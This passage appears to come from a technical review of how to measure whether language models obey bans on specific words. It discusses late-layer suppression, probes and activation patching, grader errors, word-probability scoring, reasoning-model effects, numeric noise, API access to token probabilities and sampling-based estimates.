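Undoing the ban's influence on the early layers had no effect, because the later layers could still attend to the ban elsewhere in the prompt. When the model had obeyed the ban, undoing its influence on the late layers brought the forbidden word back. When the model had used the word anyway, the same change made the word less likely, so the ban had been increasing its probability.

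The figure of +0.38 comes from patching the state at layer 27, which must reproduce the output without a ban, so it is just the average amount by which the ban had lowered the word in these successes. The layer 25 result is better evidence of where the suppression happened. Replacing the state there removed every trace of the ban from the answering position but recovered at most 0.07 of the 0.38. Layers 26 and 27 must therefore have recreated more than four fifths of the suppression, presumably by attending to the instruction. They may do less in an ordinary run, where earlier layers may already have caused some of the suppression.

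In the failures, the patch had almost its full effect by layer 24. So the ban's upward push on the word seems to reach the answering position earlier than the downward push that makes other bans succeed.

The opposite signs don't hold for every failure, however. Rana chose 50 prompts from each of five bands of baseline probability, so only about a fifth of the patched prompts came from the top band, and the patched failures mostly involved words that were not very likely to begin with. In the full experiment, most failures came from the top band, where the ban lowered the word's probability on average. A sample with the same mix as the full set would give a result closer to zero, and perhaps of the opposite sign.

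Replacing only the attention output of a single layer changed the probability by at most 0.10, so the ban's effect does not pass through one layer's attention at the answering position. This agrees with the results for Llama-2, where suppression was spread over dozens of components.

### Late suppression without an instruction

Late layers can push down a word even when no instruction forbids it, so seeing them push down a forbidden word doesn't by itself show that the model is obeying. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, and the models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1", while Llama-3.2-3B spread its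 answers almost evenly.

Linear probes nevertheless recovered the correct count from the models' states. At the last token of the word, accuracy was above 80% in most layers, even when the model went on to answer incorrectly. Accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the answer, and stayed below 80% there in Qwen2.5-3B. Datta and colleagues tested each probe on words it had not seen in training, so the probe could not have memorized their counts. The probes might still have relied partly on a related property such as word length, because longer words tend to contain more of any given letter.

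The logit lens showed that the probability of the model's wrong answer minus that of the correct one increased at the end of the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, attention in the final layer added about 9 percentage points to this gap, the final feed-forward network added 8, and the feed-forward network one layer earlier added 4. In Llama-3.2-3B, the final feed-forward network accounted for nearly all of the effect, about 7.5 points. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions showed similar patterns.

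Datta and colleagues call this suppression of the correct answer, but their measure can't distinguish it from a boost to the wrong answer. If the correct answer stays at 0.2 while "1" rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the gap grows by 0.3 without any suppression. They also analyzed only wrong answers, for which the gap has to be positive by the last layer. Better evidence of suppression comes from a patching experiment on Qwen2.5-3B. Copying one final-layer head's output from a run with the original question into a run with an altered word or letter moved the model away from the original question's correct answer, by about 10–15% of the difference between the two runs.

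The prompts contained no ban, so obedience did not lower the correct count. The late layers probably lowered it by promoting an answer that is common in ordinary text, such as "1". A ban on "Paris" could have a similar effect if the longer prompt makes a conventional opening such as "The" more likely. A late drop in the forbidden word's score is evidence of compliance only if it is larger than the drop in the same layers when the prompt bans an irrelevant word instead.

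### A constraint that a model may hold but not use

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li and colleagues argue that models often fail car-wash questions even though they have the necessary information. They tested two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, on 100 everyday scenarios. Each scenario had one version in which a hidden constraint applied, one in which it did not, and one that stated the constraint outright.

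Li and colleagues first trained probes on the model's state at the last token of the prompt to detect whether the constraint applied. The best probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B, at layer 27, and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, at layer 20. The probe's score was only weakly related to how strongly the model preferred the correct answer, with rank correlations of 0.125 and 0.224. They took this to mean that the information was present but had little influence on the decision.

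They then copied the state at the same layer and position from the version that stated the constraint. The table shows how much each model favored the correct answer over the tempting one.

| Logit difference, in nats | Before the patch | After the patch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, constraint applies | +1.40 | +7.78 | +6.38 |
| Qwen3-14B, constraint does not apply | +1.66 | +0.82 | −0.84 |
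| GPT-OSS-20B, constraint applies | +0.49 | +0.42 | −0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, constraint does not apply | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.03 |

The patch had a large effect on Qwen3-14B when the constraint applied and a small one when it did not. Li and colleagues concluded that Qwen3-14B can use the information once it is present, whereas in GPT-OSS-20B the information is present but the part of the model that makes the decision does not use it. Both halves of the argument have weaknesses, starting with the probe.

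### What the probe may have detected

The two sets of prompts that the probe learned to separate may have differed in more than the constraint. Li and colleagues kept all versions of a scenario together when they divided the data for training and testing, so the probe could not do well on the test by memorizing scenarios. But it could still have learned wording that recurs across scenarios. For example, if the versions without a constraint more often contain an extra phrase explaining why it does not apply, a probe could do well by detecting extra phrases, without any information about cars or car washes.

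The probe's accuracy in the early layers makes it a serious possibility that it detects differences in vocabulary or length rather than the constraint. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe already reached 82% at layer 2, only 6 points below its best result. Working out that a car has to be at the car wash should take more processing than that, whereas differences in wording or length are available almost at once. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose from 77% at layer 2 to 94.5% at layer 27, so the later layers added information the probe could use, though not necessarily the constraint.

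If the probe did detect wording, we would not expect its score to predict the answer, which would also explain why the score correlates only weakly with the model's preference. The low correlations therefore do not show that a model failed to use information about the constraint.

Researchers can check whether the probe detects the constraint by training a second classifier on only the length and vocabulary of the prompts. If this classifier performs nearly as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is little evidence that it detects the constraint. Researchers could also train the probe on one kind of constraint, such as closed shops, and test it on another, such as things that have to be at the destination.

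### What the patches establish

The patch on Qwen3-14B replaced the whole state at the answering position, not just the part that the probe detected. The copied state came from a prompt that stated the constraint, so it was probably already biased towards the right answer, and copying it could have transferred that bias directly. The result shows that the state at this layer strongly influences the answer, but not that information about the constraint caused the change.

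The small effect on the questions without a constraint seems to rule out a simple transfer of the answer, which should have pushed the model strongly towards the wrong action. After the patch, the state at the answering position was the same for both versions of a scenario, yet the remaining layers gave average differences of +7.78 and +0.82 for opposite actions. Those layers must have drawn heavily on earlier positions in the prompt, where the two versions still differed. Even late in the network, the answering position evidently did not hold all the information that mattered.

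A useful control would copy the state from an unrelated scenario that also states its constraint. If this also moved the model by about 6 nats, the original patch would be producing general caution. The paper mentions a control with shuffled source prompts but reports no results from it.

The failed patch in GPT-OSS-20B is even harder to interpret. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they patched only one layer, layer 20, and that a wider intervention might have worked. The model could have been using information from other positions, or it could have needed several signals at once, as in the case Heimersheim and Nanda describe. The probe was just as accurate at layer 7, and a patch there would have left many more layers to act on the patched state.

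A simpler explanation may be that the model had no real preference between the two actions at the first token after the prompt. GPT-OSS-20B usually writes out its reasoning before it answers, so that token is unlikely to be the answer, and the model may give both actions a tiny probability there. The logit differences of +0.49 and +0.05 before the patch would fit this. The distance sweep with the car wash avoided the problem by starting each reply with "Final:", but the patching study describes no such step. Before treating the −0.07 as evidence that the model does not use the constraint, the researchers would need to find a patch at that position that does change its answer.

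### The data and the grader

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited 100 pairs from their earlier Heuristic Override Benchmark and found that only four differed by a minimal edit. They built CORE-100, the human-validated set with closely matched pairs, to avoid this problem.

The probing study also calls its questions CORE100, but they are probably different. Its selection from the earlier benchmark covers 20 combinations of constraint and misleading cue, while the validated set covers 15. It mentions no human validation, and it collected its answers from commercial models in May 2026, two months before the tests on the validated set. *The Model Says Walk* also describes probing and patching on minimal pairs as a next step. If the probing study used the old pairs, the two versions of a scenario differed in length by about ten words on average, so a probe could easily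 tell them apart by their wording.

The two sets also give different results on how models fail. The probing study classifies both GPT-OSS models as tending to miss constraints. On its questions, GPT-OSS-120B missed the constraint in 31% of replies and applied it needlessly in 13%. On the validated pairs, it missed the constraint in 13% and applied it needlessly in 24%. GPT-OSS-20B was not tested on the validated pairs, so its classification rests only on the older kind of data.

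The grader is probably also less reliable on questions to which the hidden constraint does not apply. The probing study used Qwen3-32B as the grader, with a prompt from the earlier benchmark, which gave its judge the constraint even for those questions. When people regraded a sample of that judge's decisions, they agreed with it on only 75–87% of those questions, compared with 89–97% of the others.

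The fault can't have been extreme throughout the study, because the grader accepted between 50% and 87% of the models' ordinary answers to unconstrained questions. The results with extended reasoning are more suspicious. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 1% and 4% on those questions in three of the four settings, and the table gives −0.02 for the fourth, which is impossible for an accuracy. The same model was right 82% of the time on the validated pairs, where a program read the chosen option directly.

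These grading problems affect the study's claims about behavior, including its finding that every prompt meant to help made models apply constraints too often. They do not affect the probes or the patches, which used the models' internal values and token scores. The main concerns with those experiments are the wording of the pairs and the choice of position. Repeating both experiments on the validated pairs, with the scores read at the position where the answer should appear, would address both concerns.

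## How the measurements go wrong

In the first version of *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana attributed 87.5% of failed bans to priming, in which naming the forbidden word makes it more likely. In the corrected version, the word's probability rose in only 27.2% of failures. In both versions, the model broke a ban more often when the forbidden word was a likely answer to begin with. Rana changed the explanation after finding errors in the first version's calculations and in the conclusions drawn from them. Most of these errors are easy to make in any experiment that compares token scores.

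### Errors in the calculations

Rana originally calculated the baseline probability P0 by adding up the probabilities of many spellings, including "Paris", "Paris." and "Paris,". These overlap because the probability of the token "Paris" already includes replies that continue with a full stop or a comma. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.9 and a full stop follows it 80% of the time, adding "Paris" (0.9) to "Paris." (0.72) gives 1.62, although no probability can exceed 1.

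One example in the first version has this symptom. For a question about Brazil's currency, Rana reported that the ban lowered the probability of "Real" by 0.92 and left it at 0.82, which implies a P0 of 1.74. Overlap probably caused this. Overlap inflates P0 more for some prompts than for others, depending on how often punctuation follows the word, so it can also put a prompt in the wrong band.

The first version also left out the chat template, the markers that show a conversational model where the user's message ends and its own reply begins. Without them, the model might continue the prompt by adding another sentence to the question, or write "Answer:" before answering. A low score for "Paris" as the next token would then be weak evidence that the ban worked. The ban may also have less influence than in a real conversation, because the model was trained to follow instructions in prompts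 that contained the markers. The scores can't be corrected afterwards, so the tester has to run the model again with the template.

Another error affected the logit lens, which converts a layer's state into word probabilities. At the last layer, the calculation applied the final normalization twice. Normalization divides the state by its overall size and multiplies each entry by a fixed scaling factor, so applying it twice multiplies each entry by its factor twice.

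Normalizing the state twice can reverse the order of two tokens. Suppose the state is (1, 1) and the scaling factors are 1 and 3. One normalization gives (1, 3), so a token with the fixed list (4, 0) has a logit of 4 and one with the list (0, 1) has a logit of 3. A second normalization changes the state to about (0.45, 4.02), and the logits become 1.8 and 4.0. This mistake is easy to make because some software returns the last layer's state already normalized.

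Each patching measurement should change one layer of an otherwise untouched run. In the first version of the experiment, earlier patches affected later measurements, so the result for one layer could include the effects of others. For words with a P0 of at least 0.8, replacing the state after any of layers 0 to 17 appeared to lower the forbidden word's probability by 0.10 to 0.22. In the corrected experiment, the effect in those layers is below 0.01. This error may not explain the whole difference, because the corrected experiment also used a different sample of prompts and included other corrections. Researchers can catch this kind of error by rerunning the unpatched prompt after each patch and checking that its score has not changed.

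Rana had also treated all 40,000 sampled replies as independent, although they came from only 2,500 prompts. Sixteen replies to one prompt tend to agree, so they carry less information than replies to sixteen different prompts. If *m* is the number of replies per prompt and *ρ* the correlation between them, an interval that ignores the grouping is too narrow by a factor of roughly

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

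Resampling single replies instead of whole prompts can make a confidence interval too narrow, by a factor of up to 4 when each prompt has 16 replies. The first version gave a 95% interval of 2.21 to 2.33 for the slope of the curve relating violations to P0. The corrected interval, 2.53 to 3.01, is about four times as wide, though the match may be partly a coincidence because the scores behind the curve also changed. The corrected slope of 2.76 lies far outside the first interval, so a reader who trusted that interval would have badly underestimated the uncertainty.

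### A warning sign that successes share

The figure of 87.5% came mainly from a rule about attention. Rana compared how much attention went to the forbidden word in the instruction with how much went to "do not". A failure counted as priming if the word received more attention or if the ban raised the word's probability, so it could count even when the ban had greatly lowered that probability.

The first version did not report how often successes met the attention condition. The corrected version does, and the condition holds in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes. Converting those percentages into approximate counts shows how little the sign predicts:

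| | Failures | Successes | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attention to the forbidden word | 559 | 1,737 | 24% |
| No more attention to it than to "do not" | 65 | 139 | 32% |
| All prompts | 624 | 1,876 | 25% |

Prompts with the supposed sign of failure failed slightly less often than the others. In general, observing a sign multiplies the odds of failure by the ratio of its two rates:

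$$\frac{\Pr(\text{sign} \mid \text{failure})}{\Pr(\text{sign} \mid \text{success})} = \frac{0.896}{0.926} \approx 0.97$$

A ratio of 1 means the sign is equally common in failures and successes, so it carries no information. A sign that appears in 10% of failures and 1% of successes would be far more useful, even though it misses most failures.

The averages in the first version already showed signs of the problem. Among prompts with high P0, the forbidden word received 20.5% of the attention within the instruction in failures, and "do not" received 14.1%. In successes, the figures were 20.0% and 14.2%, so the average successful prompt also met the condition. Rana had noted that attention shows where information can flow and does not establish a cause, but did not apply this caution to the classification.

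The same check applies to any internal sign of failure, such as a probe score or an active attention head. If researchers look for the sign only in failed replies, they cannot tell whether it is related to failure.

### Scoring a whole word

A ban usually applies to a word, but the model scores tokens. To get a word's probability, the tester has to combine the scores of several tokens, which can go wrong in several ways.

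Calculating a word's probability starts with a list of its distinct spellings. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) tested whether models' probabilities match the chances a text implies, such as 98 in 197 for "red" and 99 in 197 for "blue". It added the probabilities of four versions of each word, with and without a capital letter and with and without a leading space. Different first tokens are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added.

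Adding logits instead would be an error. Two spellings with a logit of 2 each have a combined score of

$$\log\left(e^2 + e^2\right) \approx 2.69$$

and not 4. Adding them also makes the result depend on the arbitrary constant in the logits. If every logit rises by 10, the correct combined score rises by 10 too, and the word's lead over the other tokens stays the same. The sum of the two logits rises by 20, so the word appears to gain 10 nats on every single-token rival although no probability has changed.

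Combining the probabilities of each answer's different spellings can change which answer comes first. Suppose a model has to choose between A and B, and its next-token probabilities are as follows.

| | Capital letter | Small letter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Option B | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

Option A is the most likely answer, even though "B" is the most likely token. The logit difference between the capitals alone is 0.29 nats in favor of B, but A leads by 0.07 nats when both the capital and lowercase spellings are counted. The remaining probability, 0.13, belongs to other tokens.

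This example assumes that "a" always refers to the option. It could also be the article in a reply that begins "a city in France", and counting it toward option A would then include unrelated replies. A tester should read some complete replies before deciding which spellings to include.

When a spelling takes several tokens, the tester multiplies their probabilities or, equivalently, adds their log probabilities. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* for 41 open-weight models, which had to predict where a character would look for an object, for example in the box or the basket.

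Multiplying the probabilities of a word's tokens gives the probability that the reply begins with those tokens, which includes replies where the word continues. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.6 and "ian" follows it 20% of the time, the product for "Parisian" is 0.12. Adding this to the 0.6 for "Paris" gives 0.72, but all replies that start with "Paris" have a combined probability of only 0.6. Multiplying 0.6 by the 80% chance that the word ends there gives 0.48 for "Paris", which brings the total back to 0.6. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that without such a correction the probabilities of all possible words can add up to more than 1.

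The error arises because many vocabularies attach the space to the start of the next word, so the token "Paris" doesn't show whether the word is complete. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) discusses vocabularies that mark the end of a word, where the last token does show this. It also points out that more than one sequence of tokens can produce the same text. A model could write "Paris" as a single token or as "Par" followed by "is". Both count as writing the forbidden word, although the usual sequence normally has most of the probability.

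### How much the first token can miss

In Rana's successes with a P0 of at least 0.8, the probability fell by an average of 0.71 for the target's first token and 0.90 for the whole word.

The invented values below show how a model told not to say "cut" could produce this gap by writing "cutting".

| | No ban | Ban | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token, "cut" | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Chance that the word ends there | 0.99 | 0.20 | |
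| "cut" as a complete word | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Other spellings, such as "Cut" | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Whole word in all spellings | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

In log-odds, the first token falls by about 3.9 nats and the whole word by 5.8. A tester who measured only the first token would underestimate the ban's effect by nearly 2 nats and count the remaining probability of 0.22 as a risk of violation, even though most of it leads to "cutting". The averages alone cannot show how much of the real gap comes from shared tokens, because P0 also includes other spellings.

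The score also has to match the rule the checker applies. Rana searched replies for the whole word only, ignoring capitalization, so "cutting" passed. If a user wants to exclude every form of the verb, both the checker and the score should include "cutting" and "cuts". The fall in probability may then be much smaller for the same model and instruction.

### Measuring at the right point in the reply

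Many studies read the scores at the first position of the reply, because doing so requires only one run of the model and no generated text. The method works when the answer has to come first, but an ordinary reply often opens with a word such as "The".

*My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token scores with written answers to multiple-choice questions. For models trained to follow instructions, the option with the highest first-token score often differed from the one in the written answer. First-token scores also depended more on the prompt's format than written answers did. The paper raises particular doubts about using these scores for sensitive questions, which a model is likely to refuse to answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more robust than first-token scores to slight changes in the questions. Mistral was the only model it tested whose answers matched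 under both methods, and the two methods were similarly robust for that model.

Those experiments used older models, but a newer one has a similar weakness. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to start their solutions to mathematics problems with each of the 20 most likely first tokens. Gemma4-31B-it, an open-weight model from Google trained to follow instructions, gave the most likely token a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth about 0.0000003, a difference of about 15 nats. Yet the share of correct solutions was nearly the same whichever token came first. The version without instruction training had less extreme first-token probabilities, but they were a better guide to correctness, which fell from 70.01% with the most likely token to 55.30% with the twentieth.

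A large difference in first-token scores can thus have little bearing on the final answer. For longer replies, the tester needs the chance that the word appears anywhere. If the word has probability *h*<sub>t</sub> of starting at position *t*, given the text so far, then the probability that it appears is

$$\Pr(\text{word appears}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} h_t \, \mathbf{1}(\text{word has not appeared before } t)\right]$$

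The symbol **1** equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and 𝔼 is the average over the texts the model might write. To estimate the result, the tester samples many replies, adds up *h*<sub>t</sub> in each one until the word first appears or the reply ends, and averages the sums. If the word has a probability of 0.001 at each of 200 positions, a tester who checks only the first position would estimate a risk of 0.1%, but the word would appear in about 18% of replies.

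### When the model reasons first

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model may apply the ban there, for example by writing that it can't say "Paris" and choosing "the city on the Seine" instead. "Paris" may then have a very low score when the answer begins, because the preceding reasoning already contains a different answer.

Scores read at that point describe only the reasoning text that came before. Another run could produce different reasoning and very different scores. The overall probability of the forbidden word *w* for a prompt *x* is an average over all the reasoning texts *r* that the model might write, which the tester can estimate from *m* sampled ones:

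$$P(w \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(w \mid x, r) \approx \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} P(w \mid x, r_i)$$

Suppose the reasoning takes the ban into account in eight of ten runs but not in the other two, and "Paris" has a probability of 0.001 in each of the eight and 0.95 in each of the two. The average is 0.19, which is far from the probability in any single run. With only ten runs, the average is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.12. A hundred runs would reduce that to about 0.04.

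Averaging the ten log-odds and converting the result to a probability gives 0.007, which would make the ban seem far more effective than it is. A tester who wants to know how often users will see the word should average the probabilities first, then convert to log-odds.

To measure a ban's total effect against a control prompt, the tester needs a separate set of reasoning texts for each prompt. If the tester writes the reasoning once, without the ban, and inserts it after both prompts, the comparison measures only how the ban affects the answer with the reasoning held fixed. It leaves out any effect that passes through the reasoning, which may be most of the total. This narrower comparison is still useful for finding out where the model applies the ban.

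The forbidden word may also appear in the reasoning, as in "I must avoid Paris". The tester should count it only where the ban applies, usually in the final answer. Switching the reasoning off makes the scores easier to interpret, but the scores then apply to a mode that users may never encounter.

### Differences that come from rounding

Rounding can give the same prompt slightly different scores in different batches. In Rana's experiment, the median change in next-token probability was 0.003, but the largest was 0.18.

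A change of 0.18 in probability is at least 0.73 nats in log-odds, and more if the probability is close to 0 or 1. That would be a fairly large effect for an instruction. The typical change, 0.003, is only about 0.01 nats when the probability is near 0.5. But in 10% of cases the change was at least 0.16 nats, so under the cutoff of 0.05 nats that Huang and Liu used with another model, rounding would often count as an effect here.

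The number format can also cause errors. Bfloat16, which many models use to save memory, can represent values between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125, so logits of 20.00 and 20.05 both become 20. If the software stores the final scores in this format, two tokens with different exact scores can tie, and their order then depends on how the software breaks ties.

Averaging over thousands of prompts removes much of this noise from an overall result if the noise raises scores as often as it lowers them. Averaging helps little with a claim about one prompt, or with counts that depend on a sharp cutoff, such as the number of prompts where the probability rose. A tester can measure the noise by scoring identical prompts several times in different batches, and can reduce it by using the same batch arrangement for the ban and the control or a more precise number format.

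Hosted services add variation that users cannot control. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* warns that replies can vary slightly even at a temperature of 0. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes a now-deprecated option for making samples repeatable, but does not guarantee identical results.

### Which leading models return scores

Testers can read scores from only some commercial models, and often only with certain settings. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers have to remove requests for token probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. OpenAI's guide to the newer GPT-6.2 models lists token probabilities as unsupported.

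Google has reduced access to token probabilities. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's service for developers. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* (J_Kvt) later reported that the feature still worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. A reply on Google's forum confirmed that the 3.x models intentionally no longer return the values, but it did not cover Gemini 4.

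Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets developers use Claude models with software written for OpenAI's models. The interface ignores requests for token probabilities without returning an error message. A testing program that doesn't check for missing values could easily treat the missing probabilities as a result.

| Model or service | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
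| GPT-6.2 models | Not supported |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Up to 20 tokens per position, with reasoning off |
| Gemini 3.x | Not returned |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Up to 20 tokens per position |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | Request ignored |
| Open-weight models on the tester's own hardware | The whole vocabulary |

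The limit of 20 comes from the two companies' documentation, and OpenAI notes that a request may return fewer. An API can also behave differently from its documentation. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users reported that they could get the probability of the chosen token from GPT-5.2 but got a server error when they asked for two or more alternatives. A short test request before a large experiment will reveal such problems.

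A list of the top 20 tokens can still put an upper limit on the target's probability when the target is missing from it. Suppose "Paris" had a probability of 0.9 without the ban. With the ban, it is no longer listed, and the last token on the list has a probability of 0.0004. "Paris" must then be at or below 0.0004, so its log-odds fell by at least 10 nats. If the word has several spellings, each missing one could have a probability as high as 0.0004, and the upper limit for the word should include them all.

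Missing tokens are harder to interpret when the word was unlikely from the start. If "Paris" is missing from the list both with and without the ban, its probability could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

### Estimating probabilities by sampling

If a service returns no scores, a tester can send the same prompt many times and count how often the forbidden word appears. With enough samples at temperature 1 and without top-p filtering, the share of replies containing the word approaches its probability under the model's original scores. At other settings, the count estimates how often users at those settings would see the word.

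If none of *n* independent replies contains the word, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its probability, at 95% confidence, is approximately

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 clean replies, the limit is about 0.1%. The approximation is slightly too high for small samples, giving 19% instead of 17% for 16 replies.

The bound applies to one prompt. If a tester draws 16 replies to each of 100 randomly chosen prompts and finds no violation, putting *n* = 1,600 into the formula would be right if every prompt had the same failure rate. But suppose 3% of all possible prompts fail every time and the rest never do. A random sample of 100 prompts would still miss all the bad ones about 5% of the time, so the result is compatible with an average failure rate of 3%. Using *n* = 1,600 in this case is the same error as treating Rana's 40,000 replies as independent.

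Counting also gives imprecise log-odds when the word is rare. With *k* appearances in *n* replies, the standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{n-k}}$$

If a word appears in three of 300 replies, the standard error of its estimated log probability is 0.58 nats. A 95% interval would extend more than a nat in each direction, and with so few appearances even that interval is only a rough guide. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 nats takes about 100 appearances, or about 100,000 replies for a word with a probability of one in a thousand.

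Some services offer a way to speed this up, such as OpenAI's logit bias option, which adds a chosen number to a token's logit before sampling. Adding *b* to the target's logit raises its log-odds by exactly *b*, so a tester can make a rare token common enough to count and then subtract *b* from the measured log-odds. Adding 9 to the logit of a token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 raises its probability to about 7.5%, so a few hundred samples are enough for a rough estimate. The method works only if the model supports the option and the tester is measuring one token at one known position. In a long reply, the bias would act at every position and change the text that follows.

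Hidden top-p filtering can also make sampling misleading. In the forum thread, one user suspected that OpenAI applied a fixed top-p of 0.98 to some GPT-5 models, whatever the developer requested. If a service did this, a forbidden word outside the top 98% of probability mass would never appear, however many samples were drawn. The bound of 3/*n* would still hold for the word's probability in the service's output, but not for its probability before filtering.

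Sampling cannot realistically recover the ranks of rare tokens. Most of them never appear even in a large sample, so they tie at a count of zero. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 2 and 1.5 in a million. A tester would need roughly 56 million samples to separate them by about two standard errors. Placing one of them in the full ranking would require similar comparisons with thousands of other tokens, some much closer in probability. Showing that an instruction moved a word from rank 5,000 to rank 9,000 therefore requires access to the model's full scores.
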